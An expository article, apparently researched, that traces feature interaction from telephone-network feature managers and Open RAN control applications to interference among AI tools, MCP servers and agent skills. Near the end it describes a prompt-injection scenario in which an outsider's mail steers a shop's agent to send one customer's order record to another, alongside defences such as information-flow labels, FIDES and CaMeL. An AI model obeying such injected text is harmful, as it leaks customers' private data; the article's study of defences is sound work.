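Suppose one firm supplies Alice's screening and another supplies Bob's forwarding. Each firm can test its own feature, but neither can run the formal test on the combination, because that requires both features and both properties. The telephone company may have none of these. Nobody sees the two features run together until Alice calls Bob. Calder and colleagues expected more and more services to first run together on the live network. *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) starts from the premise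 that the firms "cannot or will not exchange information".

Handling conflicts during the call avoids some of this difficulty. The manager works with the real features, so nobody has to write a model of them, and it needs to consider only the features involved in that call. If Alice has three features and Bob has four, there are 21 pairs to consider, compared with 4,950 among 100 features. However, the manager uses computing time while people wait, and it has to act at once, whereas an engineer who finds a clash at design time can spend a week rewriting a specification.

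### What a feature manager needs in advance

The international standard for the intelligent network already included a basic feature manager. According to Calder and colleagues, it only kept intelligent-network services and other services from being active in the same segment of a call. This prevents some clashes but also rules out combinations that would have worked.

Later managers used tables of feature pairs to allow more combinations. For instance, when a subscriber with Call Waiting tries to activate Call Forwarding on Busy, the manager can look up the pair and refuse. *Apparatus for handling features in a telephone network* (Cain, 1995), a patent assigned to a subsidiary of the telephone company US West, describes a manager that receives each event in a call and passes it to only some of the features. According to Calder and colleagues, Cain's manager used tables to select features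 known not to interact.

Someone has to fill in such tables, and each entry requires information about two features that may come from different firms. A feature manager designed by Fritsche needed only one description per feature to detect conflicts. Engineers specified the effect each feature was allowed to have on a device such as a telephone, and the manager watched for violations. Fritsche still used a prepared table to decide how to resolve each conflict.

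Other researchers had the manager gather its own information. Tsang and Magill ran each feature alone in a closed test environment, recorded its behaviour as a "signature", and stored the signatures in a database for the manager to use on the live network. The supplier doesn't have to disclose anything, because the researchers only observe what the feature does. They can even record a whole old exchange as if it were one feature. But the database grows with every feature, and Reiff-Marganiec points out that a test at one exchange can't cover features at other exchanges that may later join the same call.

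The most ambitious managers start with no information about particular features and work only from the messages in the live call. Calder and colleagues found very few such managers, probably because they are the hardest to build. The main example came from Dave Marples and Evan Magill.

### Trying each outcome before choosing

Marples and Magill's manager tries out the possible outcomes of a conflict on copies of the features before anything happens on a real phone. Each feature runs inside a wrapper program called a cocoon, which handles the copying, so the feature itself stays unchanged. Reiff-Marganiec describes the method in detail. Applied to a call from Dave to Bob, who is already on the phone and has both Call Waiting and Call Forwarding on Busy, it works roughly like this:

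1. The switching hardware reports Dave's call to the feature manager.
2. The manager sends every cocoon a message that starts a transaction. Each cocoon copies its feature so that it can return to this point later.
3. The manager passes the event to all the cocoons. Call Waiting responds with "signal Bob", and Call Forwarding on Busy responds with "send the call to Carol". The other features report only that they have finished.
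4. The manager now has two responses to one event, so it assumes that there is an interaction. If no feature had responded, the call would have continued as though there were no manager.
5. The manager saves the state of the call and feeds "signal Bob" to the copies as though it had happened. If this triggers more responses, it feeds those in too, until the copies stop responding. The resulting sequence is one possible outcome.
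6. The manager rolls the copies back to the saved state and repeats the process with "send the call to Carol". If Carol's features respond, their responses become part of this second outcome.
7. Someone, or some rule, chooses between the outcomes.
8. The manager commits the choice by sending the corresponding messages to the hardware and putting the real features in the right states.

Calder and colleagues call step 7 a simple precedence scheme, but according to Reiff-Marganiec, the manager searches a database for the same interaction and reuses the earlier choice. If it finds no match, it presents the outcomes to the network operator, who picks one. Dave can't reasonably wait on the line while the operator decides, so manual selection suits a laboratory better than a live network.

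The method also depends on being able to copy a running feature. This may be impossible with old software, although an engineer could get a similar effect by resetting the feature and replaying every message it has received. The manager also has to be at a point through which all messages pass. A private office exchange has such a point, but the public telephone network doesn't.

In some interactions, one feature hides an event from another. The second feature doesn't respond, so the manager has nothing to compare with the first feature's response. Marples called these missed trigger interactions, and his method doesn't address them.

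### Rules for choosing an outcome

Reiff-Marganiec replaced the manual choice in step 7 with general rules. Some discard outcomes that make no sense regardless of what the features are for, such as routing one call to two places. Others then favour the outcomes that satisfy the most features, using priority only to break ties. For Dave's call, each outcome satisfies one of Bob's two features, so the outcomes probably tie and priority decides.

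In *Hybrid Solutions for Feature Interaction Detection and Resolution*, Kolberg, Magill and colleagues report a trial with ten features and 49 interaction scenarios. In 28 scenarios, several features reacted to the same event, and the rules always found the solution the researchers considered best. In the other 21, one feature's action triggered another feature. The researchers ran a version of Kolberg and Magill's filter during the call to handle these, and acknowledged that the decision was sometimes subjective.

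The result of 28 out of 28 is less impressive than it looks because the people who judged the outcomes had also written the rules, refining them by repeatedly examining possible outcomes. They don't say whether the 28 scenarios included any they hadn't examined while developing the rules.

### Comparing what each feature intended

*Online Detection of Feature Interactions of CPL Services*, by Wang, Xu and Reiff-Marganiec, describes a manager for Internet telephony that handles the case of Alice's screening more directly. The features it manages are written in the Call Processing Language (CPL), which is simple enough for ordinary users to write their own. The manager keeps one list of connections that a feature would make and another of connections that a feature forbids.

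Suppose Alice's script forbids calls to Carol, and Bob's script forwards all his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the manager records "Alice to Carol" as forbidden, even though she dialled Bob and her screening has blocked nothing. Bob's forwarding then produces the connection "Alice to Carol", which goes on the permitted list. The manager only has to compare short pieces of text to find the same pair on both the forbidden and permitted lists and report an interaction.

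Wang and colleagues tested the manager on an open-source Internet telephone system and found this clash between two of its ready-made features. The manager works on one server and covers at most two features per call. It would miss the clash if Alice's and Bob's features ran on separate servers belonging to rival firms. It also has to read the scripts, which a competing firm might prefer to keep private. It reports conflicts, but something or someone else has to choose the outcome.

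### Features that negotiate

Nancy Griffeth and Hugo Velthuijsen designed a way to resolve conflicts between features by negotiation. A program called an agent represents each feature or resource, and the agents exchange proposals and counter-proposals until they find a goal that all of them can accept. The agents could negotiate directly or leave an arbitrator to find a solution alone. Griffeth and Velthuijsen concentrated on an intermediate version, in which a separate negotiator runs the exchange and can suggest solutions that have worked before.

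An invented example shows how this might go for Alice's call to Bob:

1. Bob's forwarding agent proposes connecting Alice to Carol.
2. The negotiator passes the proposal to Alice's screening agent, which rejects it because its goal excludes any connection to Carol.
3. Bob's agent makes a counter-proposal: Alice can leave a message in Bob's voice mail.
4. Alice's agent accepts, and the exchange connects her to the voice mail.

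This is better than the outcomes previously available to the exchange, which were to ring Carol or turn the call away. It is possible only because someone decided in advance that Bob would accept a message in place of a forwarded call, which gave his agent a second choice. Calder and colleagues note more generally that negotiation needs prior information about when the agents' goals interfere, although this information is less visible than a table. Step 2 of the negotiation could also reveal to Bob's supplier that Alice has barred Carol.

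Buhr and colleagues used a shared blackboard, a data space that all the agents can read and change. Bob's forwarding agent might write "connect Alice to Carol" on it, and Alice's screening agent could then change the entry before the exchange acts. The agents reach a common goal through successive changes to the entry, so none needs to contact another directly. Mitel, a maker of telephone equipment, used the technique in its MediaPath product. Calder and colleagues reasonably treat that as evidence of the technique's success, but they report no figures on how many conflicts it resolved or whether subscribers liked the results.

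Amer and colleagues extended the blackboard by having each agent rate how desirable a goal is, from 0 to 100. The ratings change during the call, and in a conflict the system carries out the event with the highest rating. This could work well if one company supplies all the agents, but competing firms have a reason to give their own features high ratings.

Negotiation can include features from several firms if they all use the same method. But in the telephone networks of the time, features could hardly communicate with each other, so companies would often have had to change the network first. For that reason, Reiff-Marganiec ruled out negotiation for older exchanges.

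### Ending the call

Many run-time methods responded to a conflict much more simply, by ending the call. Calder and colleagues questioned whether this was so bad, arguing that because a single call is very cheap, ending one might at most annoy the people affected. A program that searches for a better outcome may need a lot of computing time, and the outcome might still confuse people.

The argument works best for rare clashes. If a conflict ends Alice's call to Bob, it will also end her next call under the same circumstances, and she may not know why. Ending the call also favors one feature over the other, because it keeps the guarantee of Alice's screening and breaks that of Bob's forwarding. A manager that resolved conflicts this way would need an exception for calls to 911.

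The crude method was popular because choosing a good outcome takes information. Calder and colleagues found that approaches with prior knowledge of the features offered the best resolutions, but rival firms keep that knowledge private. They hoped for help from hybrid methods, in which engineers work out general rules beforehand and a manager applies them during calls. Reiff-Marganiec's rules are one of the few examples.

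### How much reached industry

By 2002, little of this work seemed to be in commercial use. Calder and colleagues found no conclusive study of industrial use and named only two apparent industrial implementations, MediaPath and Touring Machine, the system Griffeth and Velthuijsen had used for their agents. Touring Machine may not count, because Calder and colleagues also describe it as an experimental platform and found no conclusive report on how well negotiation worked there. Most feature managers were academic prototypes. The closest to a real system was DESK, the testbed for Marples and Magill's method.

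The reviewers said they could not judge why companies had not taken up such promising techniques. They speculated that companies had so far dealt with the interactions they met pragmatically, at design time. They also said that the necessary changes to the network had proved too costly, but they gave no figures. Kolberg and Magill gave reasons that apply to the whole field. They said that researchers had often overlooked business issues and that many of their methods required detailed knowledge or extremely complex models of the services.

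The manufacturer Mitel, the British research council EPSRC and a company called Citel helped fund the project that produced Reiff-Marganiec's rules. Some commercial exchanges stayed closer to fixed rules. Cisco's *Network and Subscriber Feature Descriptions* (2011), a manual for one of its Internet telephone exchanges, covers feature precedence and feature inhibition, then deals separately with special cases such as Do Not Disturb combined with Call Forwarding on Busy.

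### Who is responsible for a conflict

If Alice ends up talking to Carol, she may complain to the firm that sold her the screening feature. The firm can show that the feature checked every number she dialled, and Bob's supplier can show that the forwarding feature sent his calls where he asked, but neither answer solves Alice's problem.

Calder and colleagues put the question as "Who owns the customer?" They listed four possible answers: the service providers, the vendors that supply them, the network operator and the users. They did not choose one, but thought the answer would depend largely on social, commercial and possibly legal forces, and that researchers should settle it before developing any new technical approach.

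The order matters because responsibility for resolving conflicts affects where the software has to go. Parlay, for example, was a standard interface that let outside firms use a network's functions. If the operator had to resolve conflicts, the natural place for a manager was inside that interface. If the service providers had to do it, each service might need its own code for handling interactions. The reviewers doubted that providers would check their services against each other's unless a regulator stepped in, and asked whether the industry cared about the problem.

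The EURESCOM P509 project, whose partners between 1995 and 1997 included Deutsche Telekom, France Telecom and Telia, had already proposed two business roles alongside its process of filtering, detection and solution. According to Kolberg and Magill, a "service integrator" would handle interactions within one provider's range of services, and a "service mediator" would handle those between providers. Creating the mediator role neither obliges rival firms to cooperate nor settles who pays when a conflict harms a customer. Five years after the project ended, the review still listed responsibility as an open question.

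### Control applications in Open RAN

Mobile phone networks now have a similar problem with their base stations. In an open radio access network (Open RAN), operators can install control applications, called xApps, from several firms on a shared controller. xApps adjust settings such as transmission power, often to improve a single measure of network performance. One xApp may raise the power to improve coverage while another lowers it to save energy.

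The Open RAN specifications distinguish direct, indirect and implicit conflicts, but researchers word the definitions differently:

- In a direct conflict, applications request incompatible changes to the same setting, as when one raises a base station's power and another lowers it.
- In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same part of the network or the same measure. One might tilt an antenna while another changes the rules for handing phones over to the next cell, so that both move the boundary between the cells.
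- In an implicit conflict, the applications interfere with each other in a way that isn't obvious from their settings and goals.

Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts by the applications' purpose. Applications in an indirect conflict are trying to improve the same measure, while those in an implicit conflict are each trying to improve a different one. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, distinguish them by whether the operator has a database record linking the setting to the affected measure. The conflict is indirect if the link is recorded and implicit if it is not, so an implicit conflict would become indirect as soon as someone recorded the link. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), from the same group, acknowledges that the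 difference is hard to understand.

Open RAN answers part of the review's question about responsibility. According to *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025), the controller is supposed to detect and resolve all conflicts between the applications installed on it, for example by giving one application priority and rejecting conflicting decisions from the rest. This centralizes the technical work, as a feature manager did, but doesn't by itself settle which firm is liable if the controller makes a poor choice.

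Some operators may prefer to keep conflicting applications apart. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, a system that runs applications under controlled conditions, measures the severity of their conflicts, and determines before deployment which ones may run together. PACIFISTA resembles Tsang and Magill's closed test environment, except that it can block an application before it reaches the live network.

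### One measured result

Wadud and colleagues tested a method that doesn't always intervene when it finds a conflict, because some conflicts do no harm or soon disappear. In their example, a coverage application requests 1 decibel more power and an energy-saving application requests 1 decibel less in the same half-second cycle. The changes cancel out, so the method predicts no change in the signal.

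The method allows for a prediction error of 3.36 decibels, a margin that covered about 95% of the errors in earlier simulated runs. The operator has set a minimum signal of −95 dBm, where numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal. If the present signal is −91.64 dBm or better, it should stay above the minimum even with an error of that size, so the method allows both requests. Below −98.36 dBm, even a favourable error of that size would not bring the signal up to the minimum, so the method reduces or blocks the power cut. Between those values, the method withholds the cut and checks again in the next cycle, for at most two cycles.

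The researchers compared three policies in a simulated network with 13 base stations and 117 devices. The averages over 20 runs were as follows:

| Policy | Decisions made while the signal was too weak | Data rate (Mbit/s) | Energy used (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let every request through | 92.8% | 68.40 | 4,512.7 |
| Always favour the coverage application | 78.5% | 76.80 | 4,425.6 |
| Wadud and colleagues' method | 58.2% | 80.15 | 4,396.3 |

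Handling the conflict clearly helped in this simulation, although the signal was still too weak more than half the time even under the best policy. The gap between the last two rows is harder to explain. In any one conflict, always favouring the coverage application allows the whole increase and blocks the whole cut, so it should never leave the base station with less power than the new method would. Yet the signal was too weak more often under that policy than under the new method. Wadud and colleagues attribute the difference to the way their method manages each intervention, but they don't explain how this produced a stronger signal.

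Wadud and colleagues also report 30% fewer interventions than with fixed priority. That figure comes from a single run, in which fixed priority intervened in all 400 conflicts and the new method in 280. In another 101 conflicts, the new method withheld the power cut while it waited, which they don't count as intervening. If those count too, the reduction is 4.75%, because only 19 of the 400 conflicts went through unchanged.

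The test covered one direct conflict between two applications. For the controller to handle another kind of conflict, the operator has to supply a tested model of how the setting affects the measure being protected. Without that model, the controller falls back on its existing policy. Under Wadud and colleagues' definition, an implicit conflict first appears before anyone has recorded this effect, so the controller would have no model to use.

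## AI tools loaded together: crowding, name clashes and data leaks

The control applications in an open radio network conflict by changing settings, but AI tools can interfere with each other before they change anything, because the model works from all their descriptions at once. Microsoft Research named this problem "tool-space interference" in September 2025. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term for cases where "otherwise reasonable tools or agents, when co-present, reduce end-to-end effectiveness". The agent may take more steps, process more text, recover badly from errors or fail at the task.

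This definition concerns the finished task, whereas the telephone engineers' formal test checks each feature's guarantee. If an agent takes twelve steps to do a four-step job, that counts as interference even if the result is correct. A data leak may not count, because an agent can finish its task quickly and still send private data to the wrong person.

### Three routes to one repository

Microsoft's main example is Magentic-One, its own team of agents. An orchestrator assigns work to other agents, which write code, run commands, browse the web and read files. Suppose a developer adds another agent that uses the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The orchestrator must then choose at every step whether to reach GitHub through the browser, the command line or the MCP server.

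The routes don't share their state. Suppose a user asks for a spelling correction on a branch (a separate line of changes) called "draft", and a proposal to merge it:

1. The browsing agent opens GitHub and selects "draft".
2. The command-line agent corrects the file in its local copy, which is still on the branch "main".
3. The MCP agent asks GitHub to open a proposal from "draft", which doesn't contain the correction.

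| Route | Branch in use | Has the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | "draft" | No |
| Command line | "main", in a local copy | Yes |
| MCP server | Whichever branch the call names | No |

Permissions can also differ, because authorising the MCP server doesn't sign the browser in. Microsoft notes that any one of these agents might have done the job efficiently alone. It presents the case as an illustration and did not measure how often such mix-ups occur.

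MCP has since made state easier to follow within a single server. The July 2026 revision removed hidden sessions, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now returns an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back with the next call. The maintainers report in their blog announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that this works better because the model can see the identifier. But an identifier from GitHub's server wouldn't show which branch the command-line agent has open.

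### A survey of 1,470 servers

Microsoft surveyed MCP servers from two public registries to find out how common the conditions for interference were. It sampled Smithery, which listed more than 7,000 servers, through the registry's API, and collected popular entries from Docker MCP Hub by hand. The researchers tried to start each server, then removed duplicates and any that were empty or failed to launch, which left 1,470.

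A program called MCP Interviewer recorded each server's tools. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote a test plan that called every tool at least once, and the program collected the results.

Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. At the time, OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and recommended fewer than 20. GitHub's server had 91 tools, and Playwright's, which controls a browser, had 29. A developer who installed just these two would have used 120 of the 128.

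Microsoft found 775 tools with clashing names. "Search" was the most common, on 32 servers, followed by "get_user" and "execute_query" on 11 each. Other names differed only slightly, such as "web_search", "websearch" and "search_web".

The length of the outputs varied far more than the number of tools. Microsoft measured them in tokens, the units of text a model processes, often words or parts of words. Among 1,312 tools it called successfully, the median output was 98 tokens. One tool returned 557,766 on average, more than the 400,000 that fit in GPT-5's context window. If an agent kept every result, 48 of the tools would overflow that window within ten calls. Long before that, their output would take up space the agent needed for other tools' results.

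Many servers also reported failures as successes. MCP has a flag for errors, but GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of the 5,983 results without the flag (59%) as describing an error. One search tool returned only "error: job". An application that relies on the flag would treat that text as an answer, and the agent might pass it on to the next tool. The conference server in Zave's example made much the same mistake when it treated an announcement as a person answering.

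### How far the survey reaches

The error figure is uncertain. Many popular servers require authorisation, which Microsoft didn't always have, so some of the errors may be refusals that a signed-in user wouldn't see. GPT-4.1's judgements could also be wrong.

A bigger limitation is that Microsoft tested servers one at a time. It counted features that might cause interference but did not install two servers together and measure the effect on a task. Clashing names in a registry matter only if someone installs both servers. If people chose from the 1,470 at random, two servers would both have a tool called "search" about once in 2,200 pairs, and a set of ten servers would contain such a pair about 2% of the time. But people don't choose at random, and someone who works with several document stores may well install several servers that search.

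The later *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) took a properly random sample of 400 servers from a registry of 24,135 and tried to connect to each. Only 195 completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 37.5% never started, and 13.3% failed because credentials were missing. Microsoft had excluded servers that failed to launch, so its figures describe only working servers.

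The researchers compared the descriptions of the 2,766 tools on the working servers. By their measure of similarity, 2.8% were near-duplicates, always of another on the same server. Near-copies by rival authors are therefore probably rare, at least outside the most popular servers. But the measure may miss descriptions that use different words for the same job.

### Names and prefixes

Model providers' interfaces reject requests that contain duplicate tool names, as Easterbrook and Payne explain in *Tool-space Interference*, so applications have to handle clashes. Without formal namespaces in MCP, each application did this in its own way. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, raised an error if two tools had the same name, while Claude Code put a unique prefix in front of each name. Microsoft recommended that MCP add formal namespaces, which keep identical names apart much as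 a dialling code separates two subscribers with the same local number.

MCP's maintainers have since standardised the format of tool names but have not added namespaces. *Specify format for tool names* (Model Context Protocol) proposed a limit of 64 characters. The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) set the limit at 128 and recommended that names be unique within a server. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the July 2026 revision, acknowledges that two servers may each have a tool called "search" and recommends a prefix to tell them apart. It also warns that server names may not be unique, so an application can't safely use them as the prefix.

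Prefixes can make tool names too long. Drupal, a system for managing websites, kept its tool names within 64 characters so that AI applications would accept them. According to a Drupal bug report, some names exceeded the limit after Claude Code added its prefix, which includes the server's name. A tool name of just over 50 characters left room for a server name of only five or six letters. Users in a forum thread, *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, report that OpenAI's interface rejected a 66-character name that MCP allows. It also rejected dots, which appear in one of MCP's examples of a valid name.

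Drupal's limit and Claude Code's prefix were each reasonable, so this is itself a small feature interaction. Even a prefix of the right length only ensures that a call reaches the intended server. The model still has to work out which of the two search tools the user needs.

### Searching for tools before using them

The main applications now deal with large sets of tools by hiding most of them. In Anthropic's version, described in *Scale to many tools with tool search*, the agent first gets only a summary of the available tools. When it needs one, it searches the catalogue, and the application loads up to five of the best matches. Anthropic turned this on by default for most of its recent models and allows up to 10,000 tools. It estimates that 50 tool definitions take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, and that the model chooses less accurately with more than 30 to 50 tools loaded. According to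 Vaughan's *MCP Tool Search by Default* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI also turned on tool search by default on 25 June 2026, for servers that support it.

The only before-and-after figures are secondhand. Cyrus' *What is MCP Tool Search?* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% with Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained much less, but it was already much more accurate without tool search. Both models are now several versions old.

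Tool search frees up space in the model's context window, but the wording of a tool's name and description still matters. Anthropic notes that "search_slack_messages" matches more requests than "query_slack". A badly described tool used to be loaded alongside the others for the model to choose from, but now it may never be loaded.

### Three conflicts between extensions

Prefixes address name clashes, and tool search addresses crowding. Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026), an article for developers by Waldek Mastykarz, describes three conflicts that can remain even without crowding. He uses "extension" to cover tools, skills and instruction files.

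In a vocabulary collision, the descriptions of two tools fit the same request. For example, a developer types "set up auth for my app" when one tool's description is "manage authentication settings" and another's is "configure identity and access". The model may pick the wrong tool, and it may pick a different one the next time.

Guidance conflicts arise when instructions contradict each other. For example, an extension's description requires version 3 of a software library, while the team's instruction file requires version 2 because of older code. The model receives both instructions, and which one it follows may depend on their order, how forcefully they are worded and its training.

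Extensions can also compete for the same task without contradicting each other. If three skills all apply to the word "deploy", the model may use all of them, choose the wrong one, or use one as if it covered the rest. Telephone engineers had the same problem with Call Waiting, Voice Mail and other features for handling a busy line, but they could give those features a fixed priority. Mastykarz instead suggests narrower wording, such as adding a product's name to the description, which makes the right choice more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

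### Adding and removing one extension at a time

Mastykarz recommends adding extensions one at a time to find the one responsible for a problem. A developer runs the same tasks with no extensions, then with A, then with A and B, then with A, B and C. If results get worse when C is added, the developer tests A with C, B with C, and C alone.

If extension C helps alone or with B but does harm alongside A, then A and C conflict, and someone has to reword one of them. If C does harm whenever the number of extensions passes a certain total, the context window is probably too full, and the developer should shorten or remove extensions. Mastykarz also compares the full set with no extensions and calls the difference "net lift".

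In his example, one extension improves results by 15% and another by 12%, but together they improve them by only 10%. The numbers are illustrative. He also reports that Microsoft has measured extensions that help when loaded alone but do harm when loaded with just one other, though he gives no data.

The method is practical because it avoids testing every combination. With 15 extensions, building up the set takes 16 tests, including the one with no extensions, while checking every pair would take 105. But it has some blind spots:

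- If C would improve results by ten points alone and still improves them by two next to A, nothing gets worse, so the developer may not look for a conflict.
- If C does harm with A and also with B, the developer can't tell whether there are two conflicts or simply too much text.
- Agents vary from run to run. If the true success rate falls from 70% to 60%, 100 runs of each set may not reveal it, because the difference between them could easily be off by seven points or more. About 400 runs of each would make the drop fairly clear.

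A developer could settle the second case by replacing B with meaningless text of the same length. Researchers have done something very similar with skills.

### What happens as the number grows

*HumanMCP* (2026) reports that three small models became about ten percentage points less accurate at finding the right tool when the number of tools rose from 10 to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. The results for skills are less consistent. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found accuracy above 90% with up to 20 skills and only about 20% with 200, but it tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were already old. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the drop came between 1 and 10 skills, and there was little change from 10 to 30.

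These studies mainly measure whether a model chooses well. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, also measured how much that choice affects the finished task. They used SkillsBench, a set of tasks that come with skills meant to help and programs that check the results. They kept only the cases where a skill improved the pass rate by at least 4%, which left 38 pairings of a task with one of two Claude models. Then they compared a library of only helpful skills with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills.

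A larger library can do harm in two ways. The agent may open the helpful skill less often, or it may open the skill and then do worse because of all the other descriptions. To separate them, Song and Wei sorted the runs by which skills the agent opened: only helpful ones, at least one unhelpful one, or none. The overall pass rate is the sum, over these groups, of each group's share of the runs times its pass rate:

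pass rate = share₁ × rate₁ + share₂ × rate₂ + share₃ × rate₃

Changes in the share of runs that use the helpful skill measure the effect of choice, which they call "skill shadowing". Changes in the pass rates with and without that skill measure the effect of the longer context. Suppose agents pass 70% of the time with the helpful skill and 30% without it. If the share of runs that use it falls from 88% to 53%, the overall pass rate falls from 65% to 51%, even though the pass rate in each group stays the same.

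Their actual results were as follows, with drops in percentage points and rounded:

| Skills in the library | Drop in pass rate | Part due to choice | Part due to context | Runs with only helpful skills opened | Runs with no skill opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful skills only | – | – | – | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 52 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 80.3% | 16.1% |
| 102 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 64.4% | 28.3% |
| 202 | 21 | 14 | 7 | 52.6% | 38.5% |

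With 202 skills, the agent opened no skill at all far more often than it opened an unhelpful one, which happened in only about 9% of runs. The term "shadowing" suggests that a wrong skill takes the place of the right one, as it did in a task about counting coins in a video. In all 26 runs of that task, the agent opened a skill for extracting video frames instead of the more helpful one.

Song and Wei reasonably conclude that choice is the main bottleneck, but their evidence doesn't show that the context effect is small. At 202 skills, the effect's 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 25.

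### Length or meaning

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested larger libraries on 82 SkillsBench tasks. They always installed the relevant skills and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. With three open-weight models, the share of relevant skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. The chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts fell less, from 51.6% to 38.6%. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, even though the share of relevant skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%.

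A developer who tracked only task success could therefore miss the problem. The three open-weight models solved about 29% of the tasks without any skills. Skills added about 22 points in a small library but only nine in a large one, so more than half of their benefit was lost.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and locations with meaningless text of about the same length. On ten tasks with 1,000 extra skills, this raised the share of relevant skills that the agents opened from 18.6% to 63.9%. Removing only the descriptions had almost the same effect. Context length therefore explains little of the failure in this test, most of which comes from having to consider many plausible descriptions while doing the task.

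When the models only had to choose skills from the full library of 1,000 extra skills, they still found 73.9% of the relevant ones. Adding a separate step that chose up to five skills before the agent started work returned task success to 51.6% and cut the average run from about 1.97 million tokens to 547,000.

This separate step is a filter and, like the telephone engineers' filters, can discard something important. With 1,000 extra skills, the selection kept on average only 1.78 of the 2.52 skills relevant to a task. The selection method also matters. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), a simple similarity search used far fewer tokens than giving the agent a full library of up to 2,000 skills, but it did worse than the full library on one benchmark and better on another.

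### Permitted tools, forbidden result

None of these measurements covers leaks. Suppose a shop gives its agent three connectors. One reads customers' order records, one reads incoming mail, and one sends mail. The shop has approved all three because the agent needs them to answer a question about a delivery.

Carol, a customer, writes to the shop. The agent looks up Dave's order by mistake and sends Carol his address. The records connector returns a record the agent is allowed to read, and the mail connector sends a message the agent is allowed to send. The rule "no customer receives another customer's data" applies to the whole system, so testing either connector alone can't show whether the system follows it. The remailer that failed to hide Bob's name had the same weakness.

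Incoming mail makes this more dangerous because anyone can write it. A model receives instructions and information as the same kind of text, so it may treat wording in a message as an instruction from its user. An outsider could use this, in an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, to influence which records the agent reads and where it sends them. Checking the connectors in pairs would miss this worst case. With only the records and outgoing mail, the agent could still leak data by accident, but an outsider couldn't steer it. An outsider could steer an agent that had only incoming and outgoing mail, but couldn't reach the records through it.

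It isn't always obvious which tools send data. A web search sends the search terms to another company, even though it looks like reading. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added another route by letting a server copy chosen inputs into a request's header, where equipment along the way can read them. The protocol's text includes a warning to developers not to do this with passwords or personal data.

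MCP relies mainly on people to prevent leaks. It recommends that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show users a tool's inputs before sending them. This could stop the message to Carol if the user notices that the address is Dave's, but a user who has approved fifty ordinary replies may not look closely at the next one.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control doesn't depend on anyone noticing. The application attaches a label to each piece of data that records who may receive it and whether it came from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the result gets the strictest label: only people allowed to receive every part may receive the whole, and one untrusted part makes the whole untrusted. For two pieces of data, a and b:

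readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

The symbol ∩ means "people who are in both groups". For the reply to Carol, the labels would be:

| Data | Who may receive it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Carol's message | Carol and staff | No |
| Dave's order record | Dave and staff | Yes |
| A reply based on all three | Staff | No |

Before the agent sends the reply, ordinary code checks whether Carol is among the reply's permitted readers. She isn't, so the code blocks it. If the agent had looked up Carol's own order, the permitted readers would have been Carol and the staff, and the code would have allowed the reply. The code doesn't have to interpret the reply or determine whether the agent made a mistake or followed a stranger's instruction. The trust label supports other rules, such as requiring a user to approve any refund that untrusted text may have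 influenced.

The main drawback is that labels spread. If the agent answers Dave and then Carol in one session, Dave's record is still in its context window. The application has to assume that anything the model writes after that may depend on the record, so it blocks even a harmless reply to Carol. Using a separate session for each customer would avoid this, but not every job can be divided that way.

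Two systems from 2025 handle this by keeping some data away from the model that makes the decisions. FIDES, from Microsoft, tracks labels for secrecy and trust and can store a tool's result outside the model's context, so that the result's label doesn't spread to everything else. In CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, a model writes a short program from the user's request before seeing any outside text. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the rules before each tool call. The developers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with attempted attacks. Both completed many of the tasks while enforcing their rules, though CaMeL completed fewer than an unprotected agent.

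Labels also don't show whether a permitted message is true. If Carol's own message contains a false delivery date, the agent may repeat it to her without breaking any rule.

Someone also has to decide the labels, and MCP gives applications little help with this. Its annotations on the content of a tool's result cover the intended audience, priority and when it was last modified, but not who may receive the data. Servers can also describe how their tools behave, but applications must treat those descriptions as untrusted unless they trust the server. So the shop would have to record for itself that Dave's order may go only to Dave and the staff.

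## AI skills that do the same job

In Liu and colleagues' tests, irrelevant skills did harm mainly because agents stopped opening the relevant ones. A second skill for the same job causes a different problem, because an agent can finish the task with either. If it picks the one the user didn't want, it finishes the task without applying the rules the user installed the other skill for.

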